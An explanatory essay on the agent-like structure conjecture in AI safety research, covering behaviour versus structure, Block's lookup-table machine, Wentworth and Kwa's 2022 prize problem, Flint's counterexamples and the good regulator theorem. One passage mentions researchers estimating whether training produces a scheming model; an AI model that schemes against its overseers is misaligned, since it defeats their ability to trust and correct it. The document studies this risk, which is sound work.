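# The agent-like structure conjecture: what it claims and the attempts to prove it

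## What the conjecture says and the terms it needs

The agent-like structure conjecture is the claim that a system which reliably steers the world towards particular outcomes, across many different circumstances, very probably contains the parts of an agent: a model of the world, a process that searches for plans, and a representation of its goals. The conjecture comes from agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that tries to define agents mathematically. Dovetail, a research group in that field, calls it a "pre-formal conjecture" in *Agent structure problem*. But Alex Altair (2024) argues in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* that a conjecture needs a mathematical statement that is either true or false, and that nobody has settled on one for this claim.

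### Behaviour and structure

Insertion sort and quicksort are two programs that sort lists of numbers. Insertion sort works along the list and moves each number back to its place among the earlier ones. Quicksort picks one number as a pivot, splits the rest into smaller and larger numbers, and then sorts each group the same way. Someone who can only feed in lists and read the results cannot tell which program is running. *When does external behaviour imply internal structure*, a post from a 2024 project that Altair led, uses this pair to distinguish external behaviour from internal structure, which everyday talk conflates.

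Behaviour is the mapping from a system's inputs to its outputs, and structure is the mechanism that produces that mapping. Two systems are behaviourally equivalent if they act alike in every situation, even if their internal mechanisms differ. As Dovetail points out in *Behavior versus structure*, every computable function has infinitely many programs that compute it, and properties such as length and running time belong to the programs, not to the function. An observer who knows a program's length or running time therefore has more information than one who sees only inputs and outputs.

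In the conjecture, agent-like behaviour means reliably bringing about a particular kind of outcome across many circumstances. Agent-like structure means an internal organisation with a distinguishable world model, search process and representation of goals. The world model predicts how the environment responds to actions. The search process accepts a broad range of goals and returns a plan that scores well on the one it is given, though it need not try every option.

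### The setting

Most work on the conjecture shares one simple picture of a system and its surroundings. The vacuum-cleaner world in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, is a small example that shows the whole picture. A cleaning machine works on a floor of two squares, A on the left and B on the right, and either square may be dirty. The environment consists of the floor and the machine's position on it. The state is a full description of both at one moment, and there are eight possible states. At each step the machine receives an observation (which square it is on, and whether that square is dirty) and performs an action: move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. The action changes the state, and the new state produces the next observation.

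A policy is the rule that maps what the machine has observed so far to its next action, whatever mechanism computes it. One policy is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. Either three lines of code or a long table can compute that policy.

If the machine's sensors showed both squares, its environment would be a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which the system sees the full current state, and that state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. Outcomes can be random, so suction that fails one time in ten still gives an MDP. But the machine sees only the square beneath it, so its environment is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), which has the same underlying model but gives the system observations instead of the state.

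Memory becomes useful when part of the state is hidden. Suppose the machine loses its location sensor and can observe only "clean" or "dirty". A fixed rule that uses only the present observation must always go left or always go right on a clean square, so from one of the two starting squares it will push against a wall forever. A machine that chooses its direction by coin toss reaches the other square in two steps on average. A machine that remembers its last move and alternates directions never needs more than two.

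The last term is regret, which measures how far a policy's performance falls short of the best possible. Suppose the machine gets one point for each clean square after every action, for 1,000 actions, and starts on A with both squares dirty. The best policy sucks, moves right and sucks again, for a total of 1 + 1 + (998 × 2) = 1,998 points. A machine that cleans A and then stops scores 1,000, so its regret is 998. The suck-or-move rule has no regret, but it would have high regret if each move lost a point, because it keeps moving between the squares after both are clean.

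Low regret in a single easy environment is weak evidence of agent-like structure. A vacuum cleaner that follows the fixed list "left, suck, right, suck" cleans the whole floor from any starting state without sensors. Altair gives the example of a maze without loops, where following the left-hand wall always leads to the end, so reaching it doesn't suggest planning. The conjecture therefore requires success across many different circumstances.

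Variety is also why the conjecture seems true. Dovetail explains the reasoning in *Agent*. Actions that help in one environment can do harm in another, so a system that succeeds in both must use its observations to work out which environment it is in. To that extent, it must have a model.

The post with the sorting programs gives a small example. Two buttons control a number, and both the starting number and which button raises it vary from run to run. A reasonably small program that always brings the number to the same value has to store which button does what, so the behaviour does require some internal structure, but only one bit of memory. With that bit, the program can follow a fixed rule of pressing the raising button when the number is too low and the other when it is too high. It never searches over plans, and its "goal" may be no more than a constant in the rule. The intuitive argument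 therefore supports only a minimal kind of world model and gives no reason to expect the other two parts of an agent.

### Garrabrant's question

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, asked in August 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture (that is, structure). His question is the earliest entry in *Agent-Structure Problem*, LessWrong's index of writing on the subject. It reached more people after John Wentworth (2022) attached a prize to a version of it in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*.

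Garrabrant did not consider the question well specified. Neither of its two main terms was defined, and Garrabrant suggested that the real task might be to find definitions that make the implication true, useful and faithful to the original idea. Garrabrant expected this to be mostly impossible, but still thought it worth trying, because a positive answer would be very useful and the attempt might show what the two terms should mean.

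Garrabrant sketched agent-like architecture as a system that has a world model and a goal, and searches over its possible outputs for one that leads to the goal according to the model. Several of these terms also need definitions. A world model might be anything that shares a great deal of information with the environment, including information about logical facts as well as chance ones. Search is harder to define because the definition has to cover everything that deserves the name. Garrabrant was happy for others to define the architecture quite differently if that made the theorem true.

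One definition makes it true at once. Let agent-like behaviour be whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce, and the implication holds, but it is empty. Garrabrant wanted a class of architectures, with at least one member, that people could pick out in two independent ways: by what the programs do, and by how they are written. (Rice's theorem, a general limit on deciding what programs do, looks like an obstacle.)

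Garrabrant also proposed a longer version of the conjecture, which requires much less of the system itself. In this version, if a program behaves like an agent, then there is agent-like architecture in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought the program to someone's attention.

The sphex wasp shows why a definition of agency might include causal history. In Russell and Norvig's account, the female drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes inside to check it, and comes out to drag the caterpillar in. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she goes back to the dragging step, and she keeps doing so even after dozens of repetitions. Her behaviour looks purposeful, but whatever search produced it happened among her ancestors. It is therefore unclear whether she is an agent or part of a larger one that includes evolution. Garrabrant wanted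 a definition general enough to count evolution, but allowed that evolution by itself might not produce much beyond this level of behaviour.

Hitting a specific target takes information about how to hit it. If any source of that information counts as a world model, and any process that gathers it counts as search, the conjecture is almost guaranteed to be true, and for the same reason an investigator can learn very little about the wasp from it.

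### The lookup table

A lookup table stores an action for every possible sequence of observations and does no further computation. For any agent that runs for a limited time, there is a table that behaves in exactly the same way but has no world model, search process or representation of a goal. This appears to refute the conjecture.

Such tables are very large. The cleaning machine with only a dirt sensor has two possible observations at each step, so its table needs a row for every sequence of one observation, of two, and so on up to the number of steps T. That comes to 2 + 2² + … + 2ᵀ = 2ᵀ⁺¹ − 2 rows. Ten steps need 2,046 rows. A hundred steps need about 2.5 × 10³⁰, and a device that wrote a billion rows a second would take about 80 trillion years to write them all. For chess, Russell and Norvig estimate that the table would have 10¹⁵⁰ entries or more, while the observable universe has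 fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell make the same point in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) with the choice between walking to work and taking the bus, for which a table would need an entry for every combination of weather, bus reliability, timing and goals.

An enormous lookup table is still a valid mathematical object, so its size does not save the conjecture as a claim about all possible systems. Size does help with a claim about systems that someone might encounter, and later work accounts for it by limiting program length. Testing alone cannot rule out a lookup table because, as *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* observes, some table can reproduce any finite set of inputs and outputs that an investigator collects.

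Garrabrant replies that somebody or something had to fill in the table's rows with actions that work, and that using an agent may be the only way to do so. If so, the agent is in the table's causal history. A critic could try to avoid the need for an agent with a short program that prints every possible table. With four actions to choose from, there are 4 to the power of 2.5 × 10³⁰ tables for the hundred-step machine, and the output would include the good ones. But someone would still have to find a good one, and Garrabrant's third clause, about what brought the program to our attention, covers that search.

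The reply fails in the vacuum world, because a loop running a simple cleaning rule could fill in every row, and that rule is not an agent. The reply can hold only for tasks too varied for any simple rule to handle, and Garrabrant offered it as a possibility, without proof. It also defends only the longer version of the conjecture, which is almost trivially true of anything people have built, because the object's history includes its builders.

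In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block had already imagined a machine that holds a conversation by lookup. Its programmers list every conversation that can be typed in an hour and in which one party's contributions are all sensible. The list is vast but finite. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. After each further remark, it does the same with the conversations that begin with everything typed so far. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would respond sensibly to whatever anyone typed.

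Block argues that the intelligence the machine displays belongs to its programmers. If it produces a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun beforehand. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. In answer to the objection that this reasoning would deny credit to every machine people design, Block says that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, even though clever people made it.

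Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends in part on the processing behind it. The conjecture needs a stronger claim, because Block ruled out only one kind of processing, the table's, and did not require all intelligent systems to share another. Block imagines Martians who behave just as humans do but have very different psychological mechanisms. A defender of the conjecture has to hold that humans and these Martians have the same three parts at a coarse enough level of description.

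Drew McDermott (2013) disputes Block's verdict in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. He argues that nobody need invent the replies, because automatic program transformations could turn a computational model of a human mind into the table. The table would be an "optimized" version of the model, so anyone who grants mental states to the model should grant them to the table too. McDermott's argument is about mental states and the conjecture is about organisation, but his example fits Garrabrant's longer version well, because the model of a mind is in the table's history and the finished table has no separate part identifiable as its world model. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, also objects to Block, but accepts that the machine lacks intelligence and holds that its linguistic behaviour shows this, not its inner processing.

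A finite table covers only a limited period. Block's table covers an hour of conversation. The hundred-step cleaning table has no row for step 101, while a cleaning rule still applies.

### Why the answer matters

Structure matters in practice mainly because of this gap between tested and untested situations. A system that behaves well on one set of inputs may not behave well on others, but its internal mechanism determines what it will do on all of them. Dovetail's researchers believe that agent structure in particular makes an AI system dangerous, because a system with a goal and a general way of pursuing it will keep pursuing it in conditions nobody tested.

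If someone proved a suitable version of the conjecture, people could infer something about the inside of a system from how well it performs. Altair hopes for a theorem that takes a model's size, how long it ran and how well it did, and gives the least amount of agent structure the model must contain. Developers already measure performance when they train a model, so they would have part of the input. Altair also hopes to make some familiar arguments about AI risk more rigorous. Researchers who ask whether training is likely to produce a scheming model often reason informally about how many of the possible models would scheme, and a theorem about structure might let them count properly.

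Altair would find a disproof just as exciting. It would mean that a system can perform reliably across a wide range of environments without agent-like structure. Dovetail expects such systems to be less dangerous, and a formal understanding of them would give developers a way to build capable AI with less of the extra burden that safety usually adds.

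## The 2022 problem statement and the counterexamples put to it

Garrabrant had left both main terms of the conjecture undefined. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa wrote down a premise and a conclusion, and offered $5,000 to anyone who could turn them into a theorem and prove it.

Kwa took the target from John Wentworth's research programme. In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth (2021) proposed to study agents by proving what kinds of system tend to be produced by a selection process, such as evolution, neural network training or competition for profit. A selection theorem states that any system that passes some performance test must have a certain property. Wentworth's list of questions for the programme included whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like internal architecture. Kwa described a theorem showing that it does as the ultimate goal of a series of posts Wentworth was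 then writing.

### The statement and the prize

Kwa's statement, as Wentworth quotes it, is that a system that steers "far-away parts of the world" into a small share of their possible states very probably has an internal world model and a search process. The probability should approach 1 as some quantity grows, but Kwa left open whether that quantity is the size of the model, its power to optimise or something else.

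The conclusion includes two of the three parts of an agent in the full conjecture. The third, a representation of goals, is implied by the search process, which needs a goal as input to return a plan.

To win the whole prize, someone had to find a precise statement and a full proof before Wentworth did. A disproof would also count if it came with a proof of a well-motivated weaker claim, and partial progress would earn a proportional share. The prize was to shrink to zero over about 12 months, as Wentworth finished the series. Kwa offered the money, although Dovetail's short history of the problem credits Wentworth with the bounty. Wentworth explained the problem in enough detail that he would be willing to judge entries for a prize. He expected people to solve the wrong problem, and asked that someone else filter the entries first if there were more than about four.

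There is no sign that anyone won. Wentworth's post and the comments under it mention no payment, and in 2024 Altair still found no agreed mathematical statement of the conjecture, or any proof. Kwa may have paid something for partial progress. But in a comment on *Selection Theorems* about two years after it was posted, Kwa reported seeing little research on such theorems since then and wondered whether the work was still too hard for the field.

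### Far away, small and robust

The term "far-away" excludes systems that control only themselves. In *Optimization at a Distance*, Wentworth (2022) draws a system and its surroundings as a network of variables, with an arrow from each variable to those it affects. Two parts of the network are far apart if many layers of variables lie between them. For example, when someone plans a party days ahead, the layers are the states of the world at each moment between the planning and the party.

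Without such a condition, a rock would qualify. Anyone can draw a boundary around a rock, call whatever crosses it the rock's actions, and say the rock is optimising those actions because it always does exactly what it does. The condition excludes the rock because the rest of the room would be much the same without it. A bacterium that follows a chemical gradient is a harder case, because the chemicals are right at its surface. Wentworth answers that the bacterium steers its own future state, which is far away in time.

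Wentworth had once raised a mathematical objection to this use of distance. Suppose a system cares about a distant outcome X and scores it with a function u(X). Each action A then gets a score as well, which is the average value of u(X) if the system does A:

u′(A) = E[u(X) | do(A)]

So a system that optimises something distant also optimises something about its own actions, but the reverse isn't always true. A score over the rock's own actions need not match any score over distant things, so the distance condition still excludes the rock.

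Tidying a room is an example of steering a system into a small part of its state space. If the room holds 20 objects and each could be in any of ten places, there are 10²⁰ possible arrangements. If a thousand of them count as tidy, someone who tidies the room has steered it into one part in 10¹⁷ of its possible states.

Kwa's premise did not mention robustness. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Wentworth's post, suggested requiring the system to steer the world "robustly", and Wentworth added the word. He was so used to assuming robustness that he had not noticed it was missing. Several of the replies to counterexamples depend on this correction.

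### What would count as a part

For Wentworth, a search process is a structural feature of a system because it is isolated from the rest. A goal goes in, a plan comes out, and that exchange summarises all its dealings with the other parts. The goal and the plan together form a Markov blanket, a set of variables that carries all the information passing between a part of a system and everything else. In symbols, let S be the state inside the part, R the state of everything outside it, and B the blanket. Then

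I(S; R | B) ≈ 0

where I is the information that S and R carry about each other for someone who already knows B. A route planner in a car is a convenient example. It receives a destination and returns a route. Someone who knows both would learn nothing more about the planner's internal state by looking at the radio.

The information only has to be approximately zero, because physical barriers are imperfect. For example, a cosmic ray can cross the blanket and flip a bit in a brain's world model. Wentworth allows this as long as the effect is random noise that carries no information from outside, which is why he calls the blanket statistical.

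The world model must also be a part with a narrow interface, though Wentworth is less sure what that interface looks like. The model is conceptually a data structure that represents the world. It takes in observations and probably updates itself, and the search process can query it. The goal probably refers to things in the model too. For example, a driver's goal of reaching the nearest open petrol station makes sense only in terms of a map. Wentworth calls the form of the queries a wide-open question. The queries also complicate the simple picture of the search process. If the search process queries a world model, then queries and answers have to cross its boundary along with the goal and the plan.

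Wentworth also sets conditions on the mathematics. The framework must represent the everyday world, so an MDP is not enough, because it has no hidden state. A model with a modest number of states is not enough either, because the number of states in a real environment grows exponentially with the number of its parts. For example, 300 light switches have 2³⁰⁰ joint settings, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a theorem that needs to list the states would be useless for an ordinary office building. The framework must also cover neural networks and living organisms without becoming exponentially large itself, though it may ignore quantum mechanics and anything else that matters little in daily life.

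Wentworth gives no credit to results that show only behavioural equivalence. Coherence theorems are the standard example. They show that an agent whose choices meet certain conditions chooses as if it were maximising the average value of some utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. Wentworth had already noted in *Selection Theorems* that only behavioural equivalence connects this utility function to the agent's machinery. The agent may contain such a function, or it may contain a set of habits that produces the same choices. He gives the good regulator theorem zero for the same reason, although both results were on his own list of existing selection theorems.

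### The compression argument

Wentworth expects general-purpose parts mainly because they take less space to encode than the many special-purpose ones they replace. In *What's General-Purpose Search*, Wentworth (2022) builds on an argument from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper about trained systems that themselves optimise for something.

A neural network's parameters are the numbers that determine what it computes, and training adjusts them until the network performs well. A compact policy, one that depends on only a few parameters, leaves the rest free to vary, so many different settings produce it. In a toy network with 20 on/off parameters, a policy that needs 5 of them fixed leaves 15 free, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 settings produce it. Only 2⁵ = 32 settings produce a policy that needs 15 fixed. A random choice of settings is therefore 1,024 times as likely to give the more compact policy.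 Wentworth expects training to favour compact policies for the same reason, although it does not choose settings at random.

When tasks vary, a general method then takes less space to describe than a list of specific solutions. Suppose a system has to find routes between any two of 1,000 towns. A stored list would need 999,000 routes, one for each ordered pair. A road map and a method for finding paths through it take far less space and work for every pair. The map is a world model and the method is a search process, so pressure towards short descriptions favours both.

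An obvious worry is that search is slow. Wentworth thinks people overrate this problem because they picture search as generating whole plans and throwing out the bad ones. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store, with little free time and plenty of shops to choose from, would instead find a gap in the calendar first and then pick a convenient shop. Efficient search of this kind relies on heuristics, which are rules of thumb about where to look. But if every new goal needed its own heuristics, a general search process would save little space.

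Wentworth gives two reasons why it might not need them. First, some methods produce heuristics for almost any problem. The best understood is relaxation, in which the planner ignores some constraints, solves the easier problem and uses the answer as a guide to the original. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls makes the shortest path a straight line, so the straight-line distance to the exit shows which corridors to try early. Second, heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. A busy person, for instance, can start with the calendar when planning a meeting, a workout or a holiday.

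Search is also recursive. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner can look for routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento and from Sacramento to Seattle, using the same method for each. That works only if the method accepts new start and end points, and therefore new goals. Wentworth concludes that training should favour a search process that takes its goal as an input over an optimiser with one goal built in. Such a process would be the kind of component the conjecture needs. He also explains that Kwa's statement includes the clause about a probability approaching 1 mainly to leave room for arguments from compression.

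Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, thinks the argument relies on the wrong measure. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that most improves performance. According to Vendrov, people associate simplicity with short programs because programmers value their own time more than the computer's. The shortest program for sorting a list probably shuffles the list at random until it is in order, but nobody would use it because it could take longer than the age of the universe.

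A network has a fixed amount of computation and memory for each answer. Vendrov's illustration allows 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Resources used for search can't be used to run a better direct policy. Vendrov sees little sign that gradient descent is biased towards short descriptions strongly enough to outweigh this disadvantage, so the trained network might be a diffuse bundle of heuristics instead. Vendrov makes an exception for tasks such as randomised mazes, which have few regularities to exploit and where search may need little more computation or memory than the alternatives. The limits look less restrictive than they did in 2022, because language models now write out long chains of intermediate steps and read them back before they answer.

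Part of the disagreement is about the word "search". Vendrov means a process that evaluates many candidates before returning the best, so he would not call most human problem-solving very search-like, because a person may consider only a few dozen possibilities directly. Wentworth counts human problem-solving as a central case, since people can take on almost any goal and plan for it. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Oliver Sourbut objects that Wentworth's definition seems to include matrix inversion, a fixed procedure that can compute the line of best fit through a set of points without weighing any alternatives. Wentworth answers a similar complaint by saying that methods for a small number of problems don't count, but a theorem would need to specify how many problems are enough.

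Vendrov also argued that if compact policies occupied most of the parameter space, engineers should be able to shrink a large model by a factor of 10 or 100, but in 2022 they managed only about a factor of two before performance collapsed. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a factor of two is already a lot of freedom, and that the free directions in parameter space need not line up with individual parameters that someone could delete. Vendrov still rejected the compactness argument, but thought general-purpose methods for producing heuristics were a strong reason to expect search, and ended the discussion substantially more inclined to expect it in trained networks.

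### The argument from disturbances

In a comment on Wentworth's statement of the problem, Ruthenis argues from what the task demands, without relying on how training works. In Ruthenis's view, a system trying to control something far away has to control the chain of causes that leads there and offset everything else in the world that affects the target. Both require it to predict the world's effects and counteract them in advance, so it needs a world model.

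The system also has limited knowledge, memory and computing power, and it keeps meeting new disturbances, so it cannot have memorised the right response to each one. Ruthenis thinks that there are general-purpose methods for extracting solutions to new problems from a world model, whatever the goal, and that systems under these conditions will probably converge on them. In an earlier comment on Wentworth's post about search, Ruthenis had argued that where failure is fatal, unfamiliar circumstances put direct pressure on a system to become general. Wentworth agreed that his argument had missed this.

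Ruthenis accepts that the argument fails if the target is sheltered. A system whose target was cut off from the rest of the universe behind an event horizon could manage with simple heuristics. So can a household thermostat, because a room rarely changes in unexpected ways. Ruthenis instead has in mind a thermostat that keeps the room at the right temperature even while a hostile human civilisation tries to cool it down. This example led to the word "robustly" in the premise.

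The argument is persuasive about extreme cases, but it has two gaps. First, a system needs to predict disturbances only when correcting for them afterwards would be too late. A thermostat offsets disturbances without predicting them, by turning on the heat once the room is too cold. Second, Ruthenis counts any internal process that does the predicting as a world model "by definition", whereas Wentworth wants a separate part with a narrow interface. A system could predict well through computations scattered across the whole of it, which would meet Ruthenis's definition but not Wentworth's.

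Tor Økland Barstad even doubts that a powerful system must search within a model of the world. People often solve a problem by converting it into a different one. Computer scientists do this with NP-complete problems, each of which can be converted fairly quickly into any other. A very capable optimiser might convert its task into an abstract puzzle and search for a solution to that. An investigator could then find the search process without recognising anything near it as a representation of the world.

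### Bombs, pathogens, exploits and evolution

Alex Flint asked whether a single system that steers distant things without a world model or planning would be enough to disprove the conjecture. Wentworth said it could be in principle, but that he would not be surprised if a counterexample showed only that the problem description had missed something. He holds a disproof to a higher standard than a proof. Flint then offered four examples, which he called naive, and granted that they didn't really rule the conjecture out.

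A nuclear bomb reliably changes a great many distant objects. Flint already suspected that the result is not a small part of the state space, and Eigil Rischel confirmed this, because the wreckage has high entropy, which more or less means that it can be in an enormous number of states. Adam Jermyn objected to the example because the bomb succeeds by brute force, since almost nothing can withstand that much energy, and does the same thing wherever it is. He suggested also requiring that the system's actions be specific to the situation it starts from. Another commenter, Shmi, had proposed a black hole as something that steers matter into a small set of states but contains nothing that could be a plan. Jermyn's condition would exclude that example too, because a black hole does the same thing to everything that falls into it.

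In the exchange about the bomb, Flint also argued that a world model and a search process are not sufficient for control over distant things. Someone could write a very general program for modelling and planning, connect it to real cameras and motors, and find that it does nothing of interest because it is too slow. The conjecture is only that a world model and a search process are necessary, or nearly so.

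Flint's next case was a pathogen that spreads through a large population and steers everyone in it towards coughing, even though a virus has no plans. Jermyn replied that a virus that never changes is not robust, because immune systems adapt to it and people invent vaccines. A virus that changes can keep up with these defences, but then it is an instance of evolution, which was Flint's fourth example.

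The third counterexample was stored software. Suppose Flint discovers a serious flaw in the Linux operating system, writes a program that exploits it, and sets a computer to wait 24 hours and then take over machines across the internet. From outside, the computer itself seems to be taking over the machines, yet it has no world model and makes no plans. Jermyn again appealed to robustness, arguing that the program works only until someone fixes the flaw, whereas a planner could look for another.

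Rischel answered the same example differently, arguing that the conjecture concerns what is very likely, and that hardly any of a computer's possible initial states include a working exploit and a script to launch it. The exploit is likely only because a person programmed it, and that person has a world model. This is close to Garrabrant's idea of looking for the agent in a system's causal history. Flint replied that hardly any arrangements of carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen atoms include a programmer who wants to take over the internet, either. A human being is far more complicated than the exploit, so the exploit alone would be more likely to form by chance than a programmer would.

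Flint's answer shows that the statement is incomplete. "Very likely" has no clear meaning until someone specifies how systems come about, because the same system can be common under one process and very rare under another. The compression argument includes such a process, the training of neural networks, but Kwa's premise doesn't.

In the evolution case, Flint imagines a species that spreads from its original home and changes the places it colonises. If the system is the whole history of natural selection before the spread, then the individual animals are like missiles it sends out, and its control over distant places is slow but fairly robust. Jermyn found this the most confusing of the four cases. DNA that has adapted to its surroundings is a kind of world model, and mating choices amount to a very short-sighted kind of planning. But both descriptions need so many caveats that Jermyn began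 to suspect that "world model" and "planning process" were the wrong concepts, and Flint agreed.

Wentworth's own test requires a search process to accept goals from a broad range. Nobody can give natural selection a different goal, so by that test it contains no search process. If it is robust enough to meet the conjecture's premise, it is therefore a counterexample.

Flint followed it with an artificial version. A central computer sends out simple robots that collect a resource and build things. None of them plans or has a world model. Each day the computer picks out the robots that did best and sends out more like them. An operator could presumably tell it to select for copper instead of iron, so this system does accept different goals. But it has no separate world model, because it tests its designs in the world itself. Wentworth had asked in *Selection Theorems* whether an agent searches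 inside a world model or directly in the world, and this system does the latter.

The factory is slow, and Flint describes a way to speed it up. The robots record video, and the computer uses it to train a predictor of how well any given robot policy would do. It then searches for policies that the predictor rates highly. This version has a distinct world model (the predictor) and a distinct planning process (the search over policies), both added for speed. The example can support either side, since it suggests that pressure for efficiency tends to produce agent-like structure but also shows that the slower factory does the same job without a separate world model. Flint suspects that an explicit model with an explicit search over it is just one way to organise information for action, and that human engineers happen to have settled on it.

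### Flint's entangled planner

Flint's strongest challenge leaves physics aside. Take an agent that has exactly the structure the conjecture predicts: it fits a world model to its data, and then searches for a plan that the model rates highly. Suppose both stages work by something like gradient descent. Flint claims that another program can arrive at the same plan without ever forming an overall world model. The program starts with any plan and repeats three steps:

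1. Sample a number of possible world models.
2. Work out how well each one fits the data.
3. For each model, nudge the plan in the direction that would improve it if that model were true, with a bigger nudge for models that fit better.

A simple example is a bakery deciding how many loaves to bake. There are two possible models of the world. Customers want 100 loaves in model A and 200 in model B, and A fits past sales three times as well as B. The loss grows with the square of the error. An agent with separate parts would first form a belief, 3/4 for A and 1/4 for B, and then choose the number with the lowest expected loss, which is (3/4 × 100) + (1/4 × 200) = 125 loaves.

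Flint's program begins with a plan x, say zero loaves. Each time it samples a model in which customers want d loaves, it changes the plan by

0.01 × w × (d − x)

where w is 3 for model A and 1 for model B. From zero, a nudge from A adds 3 loaves and a nudge from B adds 2. If the program samples both models equally often, the nudges balance when 3(100 − x) + (200 − x) = 0, so x = 125. The plan wobbles around that number, and it settles there if the nudges get smaller over time.

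The program reaches the same answer without ever computing the belief of 3/4 and 1/4. With only two models, someone inspecting it could work out the belief from the weights. A realistic program would draw a few models from an enormous number of possible ones, score them, use them and discard them. At any moment, its memory would hold the data, the current plan and a handful of models, most of them probably bad and none of them the program's best guess about the world. According to Flint, an investigator with only the machine code might find it very hard to tell which operations belonged to modelling and which to planning. Flint also suspected that mixing the two further could make it doubtful whether the program forms a world model at all.

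When a commenter called Q Home asked for a simpler explanation, Flint replied that every agent with neatly separated parts has a counterpart whose parts are not separated and which reaches the same plan in the limit of infinite time, so the best agents cannot all have neatly separated parts. Q Home then wondered whether the two jobs were really so entangled, since the program still seems to have to judge the models separately from the plan.

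Q Home's doubt is partly justified for the program as Flint first described it. One piece of code scores models against data, and another adjusts the plan. The plan-adjusting code would also work for a different goal if someone replaced the measure of loss, so the program arguably has a search process by Wentworth's definition. But it has no lasting data structure that represents the world for the search to query. If the conjecture's conclusion requires one, Flint's program is a counterexample without the weaknesses of the bomb or the exploit, because it adapts to its data and is as robust as the agent it copies.

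It does need more computation in general, as Flint said from the start. Flint thought it would be very interesting to show that the most computationally efficient version must separate modelling from planning, but did not prove it.

A rough calculation shows why that might be true. Suppose it takes 1,000 units of work to evaluate the possible models against the data and 10 units to adjust a plan. For a single goal, an agent that stores what it has learned and a program that discards it might each need 1,010 units. For 100 different goals, the agent does the modelling once and needs 1,000 + (100 × 10) = 2,000 units, while the program starts again each time and needs 100 × 1,010 = 101,000. In this example, storing a world model saves work only because the system reuses it, which fits the conjecture's demand for success across many circumstances. However, the calculation compares only two designs,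 and a proof would have to cover every possible one.

Such a proof would also have to limit running time, because a cap on program length excludes the giant lookup table but not Flint's planner, which is a short loop. A cap on running time could exclude that planner, but by Vendrov's reasoning it might also favour a bundle of quick habits over any kind of planner, with or without separate parts.

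## The good regulator theorem and the internal model principle

A regulator keeps some outcome steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claimed that anyone who builds a successful and simple regulator has to build a model, even if they don't mean to. They also claimed that a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently for survival must learn by forming models of its environment. If they were right, good performance alone would guarantee one of the three parts of an agent, the model. Alfred Harwood, a former Dovetail fellow, reports in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* that the paper has over 1,700 citations. People still dispute whether the paper shows what its title claims.

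### What Conant and Ashby proved

In Conant and Ashby's setting, a disturbance D affects a system S, a regulator R responds, and S and R together determine an outcome Z. Their example is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. D includes the wind and the angle of the bird's flight, S is the motion of the bird and the gun, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is whether the shot hits.

They measure success by the entropy of the outcome,

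H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

which is zero if the same outcome always occurs and rises as the outcomes become more varied. A regulator is optimal if it makes H(Z) as small as possible. Entropy is useful here because it also works for outcomes that people can sort into kinds but not measure, such as the species of fish in a net.

The good regulator theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its action as a function of the system's state. There is a mapping h from system states S to regulator actions R, and the regulator does h(s) whenever the system is in state s.

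In a greenhouse, for example, the system's state is the weather, which is one of three equally likely kinds, and there are three possible actions. Each entry is the temperature that results from one kind of weather and one action.

| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Open vents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frosty | right | too cold | too cold |
| Mild | too warm | right | right |
| Hot | too warm | too warm | right |

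A regulator that never does anything gets each outcome a third of the time, so H(Z) = log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. One that always opens the vents gets "right" two times in three, which gives an entropy of about 0.92 bits. The best regulator heats in frost, opens the vents in heat, and in mild weather takes either of the two actions that work. The outcome is then always "right", so the entropy is zero.

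The main step of the proof is to show that an optimal regulator never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state. Suppose the greenhouse regulator tosses a coin in frosty weather to choose between heating and doing nothing. The outcome is then "right" with probability 5/6 and "too cold" with probability 1/6, which gives an entropy of about 0.65 bits. The regulator could lower the entropy by always heating in frost, because moving probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one always makes the distribution more uneven.

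The only mixing left is between actions with the same outcome, such as doing nothing and opening the vents in mild weather. That does no harm, but Conant and Ashby call it unnecessary complexity. If the regulator picks one of the two actions and sticks to it, its action becomes a function of the weather, which completes the proof. (They assume, to keep the proof short, that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes.)

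### Why the slogan overstates the result

The title refers to every good regulator, but Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models. One example is the greenhouse regulator that tosses a coin in mild weather. Their theorem excludes it only by requiring simplicity.

Even for the simplest regulators, the mapping can discard most of the information about the system. A greenhouse regulator that opens the vents in both mild and hot weather is optimal and deterministic, but its actions don't distinguish the two. If we change one entry in the table so that open vents give the right temperature even in frost, a regulator that always opens the vents produces zero entropy in the outcome. Its mapping is constant, but it still counts as a model of the weather under Conant and Ashby's definition, even if it is only a hook that holds the vents open.

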